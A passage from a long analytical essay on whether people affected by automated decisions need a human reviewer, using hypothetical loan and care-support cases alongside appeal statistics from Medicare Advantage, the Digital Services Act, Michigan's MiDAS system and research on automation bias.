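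However, the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who made it. A factory owner answers for what the machines produce, and a director of Ana's lender could answer for the scorecard. That would require only a human somewhere in the institution. But a director who has never seen Daniel's form can defend only the points system in general. If Daniel objects that the system misjudges him, she has to look at his case before she can respond, which amounts to hearing an appeal. Answerability is therefore a reason to give people who challenge a decision a human reviewer, but not a reason to have humans make the thousands of first decisions that nobody disputes.

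*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues, in a related objection to AI judges, that predicting a judgment from correlations in texts does not supply the rationale a valid decision needs. The objection has little force against Ana's scorecard, because the lender can state and defend the rule it applies.

### Judges who could be judged

People often defend human involvement on the grounds that people catch machines' errors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that defence to weaken as technology improves, so they look for one that does not depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant herself, and this makes her judgement part of a system in which citizens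 govern themselves. Software cannot stand trial, and they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it can.

If they are right, even a machine that made fewer mistakes than any jury should not replace one. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. That objection is not quite decisive, since a prisoner can have a right to ask someone for mercy without a right to receive it.

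*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) offers a better reply. It accepts that human judges should themselves be subject to the kinds of decisions they impose, but argues that this requirement serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, a judge who could be put on trial has a reason not to be harsh or self-serving. Software has no interests, so it may not need that restraint. But the people who configure it do have interests, and the official who set Daniel's threshold may never need a carer.

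Role-reversibility suits Daniel's case better than Ana's, because anyone can fall ill, and a reviewer who imagines Daniel's mornings may see what the form leaves out. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson developed the idea for criminal trials, where citizens judge one another on behalf of the state, and applying it to a private lender is a stretch. An appeal could satisfy the argument, but only if the reviewer decides the case afresh, because someone who only checks that the points add up to 6 is not really judging Daniel.

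### Cases that the rule did not foresee

Whoever designed Daniel's form did not think of someone who can do any one of the tasks but is too exhausted to do them all. A person who talks to him can notice his exhaustion, which would count as overruling evidence. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what people can quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. In Daniel's case, the agency wanted to know whether he can manage without help, but the software counts the tasks he can do.

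Cen and Raghavan observe that a human decision-maker can take due care over a case, but that it is unclear what due care means for a data-driven rule. They propose a way to assess such rules rather than demanding that people decide every case. The argument from discretion doesn't require that either. Most cases are routine, so software can make the first decision as long as people with unusual cases can appeal to a human.

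Huq replies that a reviewer can use an unexpected fact only if the law allows it. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, settles in advance what counts, while a standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, leaves room for circumstances. If the legislature set a rule that only people with 10 points get a carer, a human reviewer would have to end Daniel's support just as the software did. If the law instead sets a standard by entitling anyone who cannot manage alone to care, and the points are the agency's shortcut, she can disregard them.

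Huq also thinks that when a model omits an important fact, the agency should improve the model instead of correcting one case at a time. It could ask how many tasks a claimant can do in one morning, which would also help people in Daniel's position who never appeal. But the agency has to learn about the problem first, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults in a system. Daniel also needs his own decision corrected while the agency redesigns its form, so that he gets breakfast in the meantime.

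### Being heard

Even if the agency is right that Daniel no longer qualifies, it may still owe him a hearing. Buijsman quotes the legal theorists Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that a fair procedure lets people be heard and present evidence even if the right result does not depend on it. If they are right, and if only a person can hear Daniel in the relevant sense, an appeal decided by software could still treat him unfairly, even if the software decides perfectly. Others value hearings for their effects. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official with obeying the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later work has challenged this evidence.

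Huq doubts that human attention is always respectful. In a busy welfare office, an official may judge a person in minutes, take a dislike to her, or make her discuss her failings with a powerful stranger. He cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Daniel might rather fill in a form about how he washes than tell an official. Huq suspects that the demand for a human reviewer may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

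These examples show that some people would rather deal with a machine, but others may still have good reasons to want a person. The agency could respect both preferences by letting claimants choose.

The timing of the hearing matters too. Ana can usually wait a few weeks to be heard, but Daniel would spend those weeks without a carer, so in his case this argument favours a hearing before the care stops. The agency could have a person make the first decision, or keep the carer on until the appeal is over.

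### Refusing to apply a bad rule

An official can refuse to apply a rule she considers indefensible. If an agency needs hundreds of officials to end people's care, some of them may object, whereas software can apply a new threshold to everyone overnight. Huq describes human involvement as a kind of friction on state power, and gives the example of drones that could kill without a human operator. He also grants that leaving the final decision to a person can keep the law open to revision.

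This would prove that an institution needs people who can say no, but not that they must hear individual appeals. Officials can also refuse to apply good rules, or apply bad ones because they fear for their jobs. Huq adds that a right individuals must invoke on their own does little to correct an imbalance of power, and that a political system can place its checks elsewhere.

Even if Daniel won his appeal, the form could stay the same for everyone else. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which would let people with similar illnesses challenge the form together. If the agency refused to change it, they could ask a court to rule it unlawful. The argument for human officials is probably strongest in court, because courts restrain the rest of the state. Paar (2026) argues that making room for AI judges would require radically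 rethinking what the judiciary does in a democracy.

### Catherine Taylor and Elizabeth Taylor

Huq tests his view on a true story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody noticed the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is much like Ana's, and seems to show why people need a human reviewer.

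Huq answers that a mistake does not by itself establish a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so society accepts that they will convict some innocent people. For him, the important question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed. Adding a reviewer could make that system worse, because the people who appeal will include "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the software correctly refused but who hope to win anyway. His reasoning amounts to a simple sum:

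change in errors = (correct refusals appealed × share of them reversed) − (mistaken refusals appealed × share of them reversed)

An appeal to a human can add more errors than it corrects if the reviewer reverses too many correct decisions. Suppose 80 people appeal against correct refusals and 20 against mistaken ones. If the reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the mistaken refusals, she corrects 16 errors. If she also reverses 10 per cent of the correct refusals, she adds 8 errors, and the total falls by 8. If she instead reverses 25 per cent of them, she adds 20, and the total rises by 4. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a short restatement of Huq's position, gives a hypothetical example in which wealthy parents get their children's low grades raised even though the grades were correct.

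Huq's main historical example is American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The comparison with appeals is imperfect because those judges were sentencing every defendant, not investigating a particular alleged error.

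The sum is correct, but it counts all errors as equally bad. If leaving someone like Daniel without care is twice as bad as paying for a carer he doesn't need, correcting 16 mistaken refusals outweighs adding 20 mistaken approvals. Huq rightly warns that mistaken approvals have victims too, such as a needier claimant who misses out or a person attacked by a released defendant. The result also depends on the kind of dispute. Reviewers should rarely be fooled when documents can prove whose missed payment it was, but they may often misjudge whether a defendant will keep a promise to behave. Courts also accept some risk of wrongful convictions, but they still hear appeals against convictions.

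### Prejudice, consistency and cost

Other opponents point out that people are prejudiced, tired and inconsistent. Two reviewers might treat Daniel and a neighbour with the same illness differently, whereas software gives the same answers the same points. Solove and Matsumi object that this comparison is too simple, because decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle, and may never be. Consistent scoring can also overlook differences that matter, since a form that ignores exhaustion gives Daniel the same points as someone who can wash, dress and cook without a rest. But Solove and Matsumi concede that people often review the output of algorithms badly, so their argument is a stronger case for keeping some decisions away from software than for adding a reviewer afterwards.

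Cost is a stronger objection to human appeals. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that procedural safeguards use limited resources, so at some point adding another costs much more than it is worth. Spending a few minutes on Ana's records would probably be worth the cost, but an hour-long hearing about a ten-euro phone contract might not be.

If human attention is scarce, the people who need it most may not get it. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for an exception that lets elites deal with people while everyone else deals with software. Examples include clients who can pay for human lawyers and the few online platform users whose posts get human review. This is a reason to give everyone a right to human review in important cases, since a lender could otherwise reserve it for its best customers.

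### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, and people should be able to enforce the right in court. These requirements go beyond calibration in the statistical sense, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the applicants given an 80 per cent chance of repaying do repay. Huq leaves most of the details to later work. The proposal is attractive because correcting a bad system helps everyone it classifies, including people who would never appeal.

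The right would do little for Ana, because the flaw is in her file and not in the data behind the scorecard. Huq could extend the right to cover accurate inputs, but then a person or a machine would have to examine Ana's claim that the entry is false. That amounts to an appeal, although not necessarily to a human.

Daniel would benefit more, because he could argue that the points system misjudges people whose strength runs out. He could also point out that Huq concedes machines should not decide where there is no good measure of what matters, or where the decision has an ethical component. How much exhaustion a person should have to bear before the public pays for help is partly an ethical question, and no record of past claims can settle it. By Huq's criteria, a person should perhaps have made the first decision about Daniel.

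### Contesting as a right with its own procedures

Systemic checks and individual appeals can also work together. Kaminski and Urban note in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American proposals focus on regulating whole systems in advance. They argue for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process.

According to Kaminski and Urban, a law creating such a right can set out detailed steps or state a general standard, and it can cover only the procedure or also give people substantive rights. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is a general standard that leaves the steps to the organisation. American law on credit card billing errors is much more detailed. The customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must normally acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and the customer need not pay the disputed amount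 in the meantime.

A similar procedure for Daniel might show him the points for each answer, set a deadline he can meet, let him keep his carer until the decision, let him explain his mornings, and give him a written reply. Most of these steps would help him whether a person or a machine decides the appeal. Without them, a human reviewer could be useless, for example if Daniel never learns that he may send her a letter from his doctor. The right to contest therefore does not by itself prove that the reviewer must be human, but it provides the procedure that a human reviewer would need to help.

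### Where Ana and Daniel need a person

American courts have considered how soon officials must hear someone like Daniel. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stopped welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that decisions about them usually relied on medical reports.

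Daniel has a better case for an early hearing than the claimant in *Eldridge*. He would lose daily help at once, and his form is less informative than a doctor's report. A short conversation could reveal what the form omits.

| Argument | Ana's refusal | The end of Daniel's support |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Someone at the lender who answers for its records | A reviewer who has examined his case |
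| Role-reversibility | Little reason to require a person | A reviewer who decides afresh |
| Discretion | None needed, because payment history already counts | A person on appeal, if the law is a standard |
| Being heard | A person on appeal, if she wants one | A person before the support stops |
| Checks on power | A regulator outside the lender | A court or other body that can reject the form |

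Ana would need a person mainly for practical reasons. For example, a program could reject a genuine document because its format is unfamiliar, and she would need somebody she could reach if the automatic correction failed. Daniel needs a person with discretion, and the arguments support involving that person before his carer stops coming.

Having a person review an appeal is not enough if she only approves what the software proposes. Buijsman warns against "relegating humans to the position of checking outputs", and prefers to give the software and the person different tasks. In one of his examples, software suggests tests for a patient who may have sepsis, and a doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. Daniel's agency could similarly use software to suggest questions about his illness, and leave the decision to the official who asks them.

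Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly enough. Every other claim goes to an employee, who evaluates it without AI assistance and treats it as a complicated case that needs human attention. The insurer pays a sizeable share of these claims, and an employee can explain why each of the others was rejected. The agency could copy this design by letting software renew support but never end it.

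Ana's lender could do the same with refusals. This would take some staff time, and the employee would still have to ask Ana about the missed payment.

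## Who appeals and how often decisions are reversed

However careful the lender's reviewer is, she can only help people who appeal. The share of mistaken refusals that appeals correct therefore depends on two other shares:

share of errors corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. Ten per cent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 2 per cent of the rightly refused, so the lender receives 100 + 180 = 280 appeals. Its reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that are appealed and 10 per cent of the correct ones, so 80 + 18 = 98 appeals succeed. The lender can truthfully report that 35 per cent of appeals succeed, but it has corrected only 80 of its 1,000 errors, or 8 per cent.

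Better explanations could help more people notice mistakes. If 40 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal instead of 10 per cent, the same reviewers correct 320 errors. But if the reviewers rubber-stamp most of the software's decisions, and reverse only 10 per cent of refusals whether they are right or wrong, the lender corrects 40 errors, half as many as before it improved its explanations.

| Share of errors corrected | Reviewers reverse 10% of mistaken refusals | Reviewers reverse 80% of mistaken refusals |
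|---|---|---|
| 10% of the wrongly refused appeal | 1% | 8% |
| 40% of the wrongly refused appeal | 4% | 32% |

The effects of explanation and review multiply, so improving one achieves little while the other is poor. Better explanations lead to 240 more corrected errors if the reviewers are good, but only 30 more if they are bad. Better reviewers correct 280 more errors if many people appeal and 70 more if few do.

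The gain from better explanations could be smaller, because people who appeal without much help may have the clearest evidence, and new appellants would then win less often. But a good explanation might also persuade some rightly refused applicants not to appeal, which would leave reviewers more time for everyone else.

### What a reversal rate can hide

An outsider who knows only that 98 of 280 appeals succeeded cannot work out how many of the 10,000 refusals were wrong. In the example, 1,000 were wrong, and wrongly refused people were five times as likely to appeal as the others. If everyone were equally likely to appeal, the same appeal figures would mean about 3,570 errors. If half of all wrongly refused people appealed, they would mean only 200. To estimate the number, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed refusals.

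American health insurance has the same problem on a much larger scale. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled people at public expense, and often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

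Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all refusals. If each of those reversals corrected an error, at least 9 per cent of the refusals were wrong. In theory the share could be as high as 98 per cent, because most refusals were never appealed. Some reversals may not have corrected an error because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. The insurer could then have been right to refuse it until someone sent them, though the patient still had to wait for treatment.

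Reversal rates also vary between insurers, from 51.0 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene. Kaiser had the lowest reversal rate even though it also had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and one might expect that when few people appeal, only the strongest cases go forward. In the traditional Medicare programme, which the government runs itself, only 28.7 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2022. That does not show that the government made fewer mistakes, since it requires advance approval for far fewer services.

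These figures also do not measure how often software is wrong. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review some requests, but the totals insurers report to the government do not separate refusals that software made or influenced from the rest.

### Complaints about online platforms

Users complain to online platforms far more often than patients appeal to insurers. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports that very large platforms published under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million internal complaints, and in 39.1 per cent of these they reversed the original decision at least partly. The rate was 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN and 9.6 per cent at YouTube. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how they ended. Over the first two years of the system, platforms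 reversed 30 per cent of 165 million contested decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). All these totals include decisions by both software and human moderators.

How often complaints succeed also depends on what they are about. HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested what happens when users report illegal posts. It found that 24 per cent of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2 per cent in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament.

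If a platform rejects a complaint, the user can take it to an independent out-of-court body, but few users do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms reported rejecting. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. Maynard suggests that only the stronger cases may get that far, or that platforms may judge themselves too generously.

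A third explanation is that platforms lost many cases by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users won 88 per cent of them, but in 72 per cent of all cases the centre decided for the user without reviewing the disputed content, because the platform had not sent it. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. That figure includes many complaints about posts that a platform had left up. The rate was 52 per cent for posts that a platform had removed and 35 per cent for suspended accounts, though the centre had the material to review fewer than 150 suspensions.

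Users who win by default may still not get their accounts back. The decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried them out. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 cases over posts left online, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful in which the platform complied. The formula therefore needs a third share, the proportion of successful appeals that the institution acts on. If reviewers reverse 32 per cent of all errors but the institution carries out only a quarter of those reversals, it corrects 8 per cent of all errors.

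### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan is a rare case in which officials reviewed decisions that nobody had appealed. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked, based on the complaint of people who had sued over false accusations.

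MiDAS spread a claimant's income evenly over each quarter, much as Robodebt did over a whole year, so it could flag her for possible fraud even if she had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. It then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, with questions such as whether she had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why it had flagged her. If she did not answer within ten days, the system determined that she had committed fraud. A later appeals court ruling, published by FindLaw, also describes this rule.

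In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state's Talent Investment Agency reported the results of its review of the cases from this period that people had not appealed. MIRS News Service reported 43,928 reversals overall.

| Cases without an appeal | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
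| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** |

The agency had resolved only 4,955 other cases through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. Even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only a tenth of the false findings:

4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 43,928) ≈ 10 per cent

People who appealed usually won. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The review showed that most people who had not appealed were also innocent of fraud, so the high success rate cannot be explained by assuming that only innocent people appealed.

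A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much, but without intending fraud. The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, so someone who had received 1,000 dollars too much would owe 5,000 dollars instead of 1,000. In other cases, the agency had been wrong about when people earned their wages. By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had reversed 6,872 findings in cases that had involved some staff, and it had averaged quarterly wages in 72 per cent of them.

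### Why people do not appeal

Many people in Michigan did not know there was anything to appeal. The software sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, and it could investigate claims up to six years old. According to the complaint, the agency also mailed letters to old addresses, and the notice gave no facts to support the accusation. Patti Jo Cahoo said she learned of a 2014 finding only in 2015, when she applied for benefits again and the agency turned her down. By then the 30-day appeal period could easily have passed. Michigan Public's *“Harsh result” state says, but some in wrongful unemployment fraud claims waited* (2017) reports that even after officials had acknowledged the system's errors, the state argued in court that some of the wrongly accused had waited too long.

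Others know about the decision but not about their rights. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 people, commissioned by the Dutch regulator and published in April 2026, 37 per cent did not know they could ask for human intervention in an important automated decision. More people knew they could have their data corrected or deleted (81 per cent).

About one in five respondents said that an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation and 39 per cent complained to nobody. The people who had not complained gave these reasons:

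| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could complain | 31% |
| Did not know where or how | 27% |
| Did not think it was serious enough | 20% |
| Saw no point | 18% |

These shares come from only about 110 people, and the question was not limited to decisions by software. But the answers suggest that lack of information stops more people than lack of interest. An explanation that names the office to contact and the deadline could help with the two most common reasons. Platforms often fail to provide this information. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about out-of-court bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists this among five main problems.

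The effect of cost is harder to judge, because a fee can deter both good and bad appeals. The EU's eleven out-of-court bodies are all free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which a platform's decisions became more accurate when users could appeal to an outside body. Users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the result bound the platform. Sullivan and his colleagues write from a partnership of technology companies, which would save money if fewer users complained, but the experiment does support them. A refundable fee should discourage people who expect to lose more than people who are sure they are right. But someone who has just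 lost her benefits by mistake may not know she is right, and may not have the money to spare for a fee.

Appeals also take time. Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). A representative of the claimants complained to the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only for the case to be dismissed. The lawsuit alleged that the agency left more than 90 per cent of calls about appeals unanswered. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account.

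A decision can take away the money a person needs while she appeals. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that people accused through MiDAS lost their benefits at once. Many of those who sued had their wages garnished by the state, and some lost their homes. A person in that position may accept a repayment plan or any job she can find before she has prepared an appeal. Letting her keep the benefit until her appeal is heard would remove this pressure, although the agency might be unable to recover the money if she loses.

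People may also fear complaining too often, because the Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly make clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, more than 1.5 million at YouTube. Many of those complaints may have been worthless, but the platforms that rejected them also decided whether they were unfounded.

### Help from AI in writing appeals

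Chatbots could lower several of these barriers, since they can explain a right, find the correct office and draft a letter in minutes. There is no clear sign of this in the totals yet. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.7 per cent in 2023, but was 11.5 per cent in 2024, when ChatGPT was already popular. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in between it had started accepting cases about Instagram and suspended accounts, and campaign groups had sent it many disputes. Neither set of figures separates people who used AI from those who did not.

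DoNotPay, a simple chatbot that helped drivers contest parking fines, had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases (64 per cent) by 2016, according to its creator. This figure does not show how many of those drivers would have appealed without the chatbot, or how many would have won with a letter of their own.

Making appeals easier would not necessarily reduce errors. Suppose a chatbot leads half of the lender's 10,000 refused applicants to appeal, whether or not their refusals were correct. The reviewers would receive 5,000 appeals instead of 280, with 500 against mistaken refusals and 4,500 against correct ones. If they still reversed 80 per cent of the mistaken refusals and 10 per cent of the correct ones, they would correct 400 errors and introduce 450 new ones. They would also have almost 18 times as many cases to read, and would probably read them less carefully.

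A chatbot would be more useful if it first checked whether the applicant had grounds to appeal. It could ask Ana for her bank statements and compare them with the lender's file. It would then encourage her to appeal, but might advise against it if the missed payment was hers.

### Correcting mistakes for people who never appeal

One successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects many other people, and the institution can look for them without waiting for each one to come forward. Michigan eventually did this after lawsuits and pressure from politicians, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

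Australia's government ignored similar warnings about Robodebt. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, published by the Australian Department of Social Services, a minister cited the official inquiry's finding that a tribunal had rejected the use of income averaging in at least 424 cases. The people in those cases won their appeals, but the government neither challenged the rulings in court nor changed its policy, and the system kept sending notices to others on the same basis. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a federal judge who concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by challenging the rulings or changing the policy.

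Ana's lender would face this choice on a smaller scale. Once she proved that a stranger had missed the payment, it could correct only her file, or it could also search for other applicants whose records it had matched by name alone, including people who assumed the refusal was correct and never thought to appeal.

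## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

In the earlier example, the lender's reviewers reversed either 80 or 10 per cent of the mistaken refusals they saw. Researchers have tested how well caseworkers, teachers, recruiters and judges catch a machine's errors. The results vary widely, partly because reviewers can approve a wrong decision for several reasons.

### How review becomes rubber-stamping

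One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a strict way to measure it, which is to count how often someone makes a correct judgement and then switches to the software's wrong output after seeing it.

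A reviewer with a daily quota may have no time to form an independent judgement. Findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and the effect may depend on the task. Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that recommends decisions to caseworkers, who officially have the final say. One research participant pointed out that Avola's entry in a public register could not show the conditions caseworkers worked in, such as whether they were short of time or had to justify any disagreement in a report that quality-assurance staff would check.

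Reviewers may also follow recommendations because they fear blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, American bail judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. If judges follow recommendations so that they can point to them when something goes wrong, teaching them about automation bias will not help much.

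Finally, a careful reviewer who judges the case for herself can still approve a wrong decision, because her file contains only the data the model used. An employee who checks Ana's refusal before it goes out will read the same false record of a missed payment ten months ago, add up the points and get 390.

### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they do override the software, they often replace a good decision with a worse one. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output do not reliably prevent this.

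The second flaw follows from the first, because requiring oversight that does not work makes a faulty system look safe and lets an agency go on using it. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

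Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. He objects that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only to reach sentences they would have reached anyway.

Green is equally doubtful about human review after an automated decision, because it often comes after the harm is done and the reviewer still has to judge when to override the software. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, shares some of his doubts, warning that just including a human is unlikely to prevent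 harmful outcomes and that oversight must be carefully structured (EDPS, 2025).

### Professionals who see right and wrong outputs

A reviewer is useful only if she changes wrong outputs more often than right ones. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Most also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong.

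Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, got 76 per cent. But caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much on easy questions they could have answered alone, where a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. They trusted it too little on hard questions, where they needed help. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, although copying it would have given them 100.

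In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) set a task closer to reviewing a refusal. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the right mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others.

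When a mark that was too harsh was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still about 1.4 points from the correct one on average. When it was attributed to AI, the gap was 22 per cent larger. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous. If lending staff behave the same way, they will be least likely to correct the software when its assessment is too harsh.

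More accurate software can make human review worse. Buijsman describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters used AI to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system also spent less time on the candidates and clicked on fewer things, apparently because they expected the system to be right.

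Some experiments find no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found none in three experiments, including one with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests another reason why results differ. Several of the studies that found automation bias had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting reoffending. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work.

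### Whether explanations help reviewers

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the reasons made evaluators rely more on the AI instead of improving their judgement. This happened even when the recommendation was wrong, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The experiment measured correctness against the verdict of an expert panel, which is less certain than the right answer to a question about food stamp rules.

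Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Explanations were more useful when they revealed an objectionable reason. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to override the AI when its explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or not White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. If a lender pays reviewers according to profit, they may therefore avoid finding out whether the AI has discriminated.

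On the whole, explanations in these experiments did more to make people agree with recommendations than to help them tell right ones from wrong ones. An explanation that cites a missed payment would help Ana's reviewer only if the reviewer had something to compare it with.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges often override algorithms, so it is harder to accuse them of rubber-stamping. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated whether those overrides improved bail decisions in a large American city. A judge who releases fewer defendants will see less misconduct regardless of skill, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

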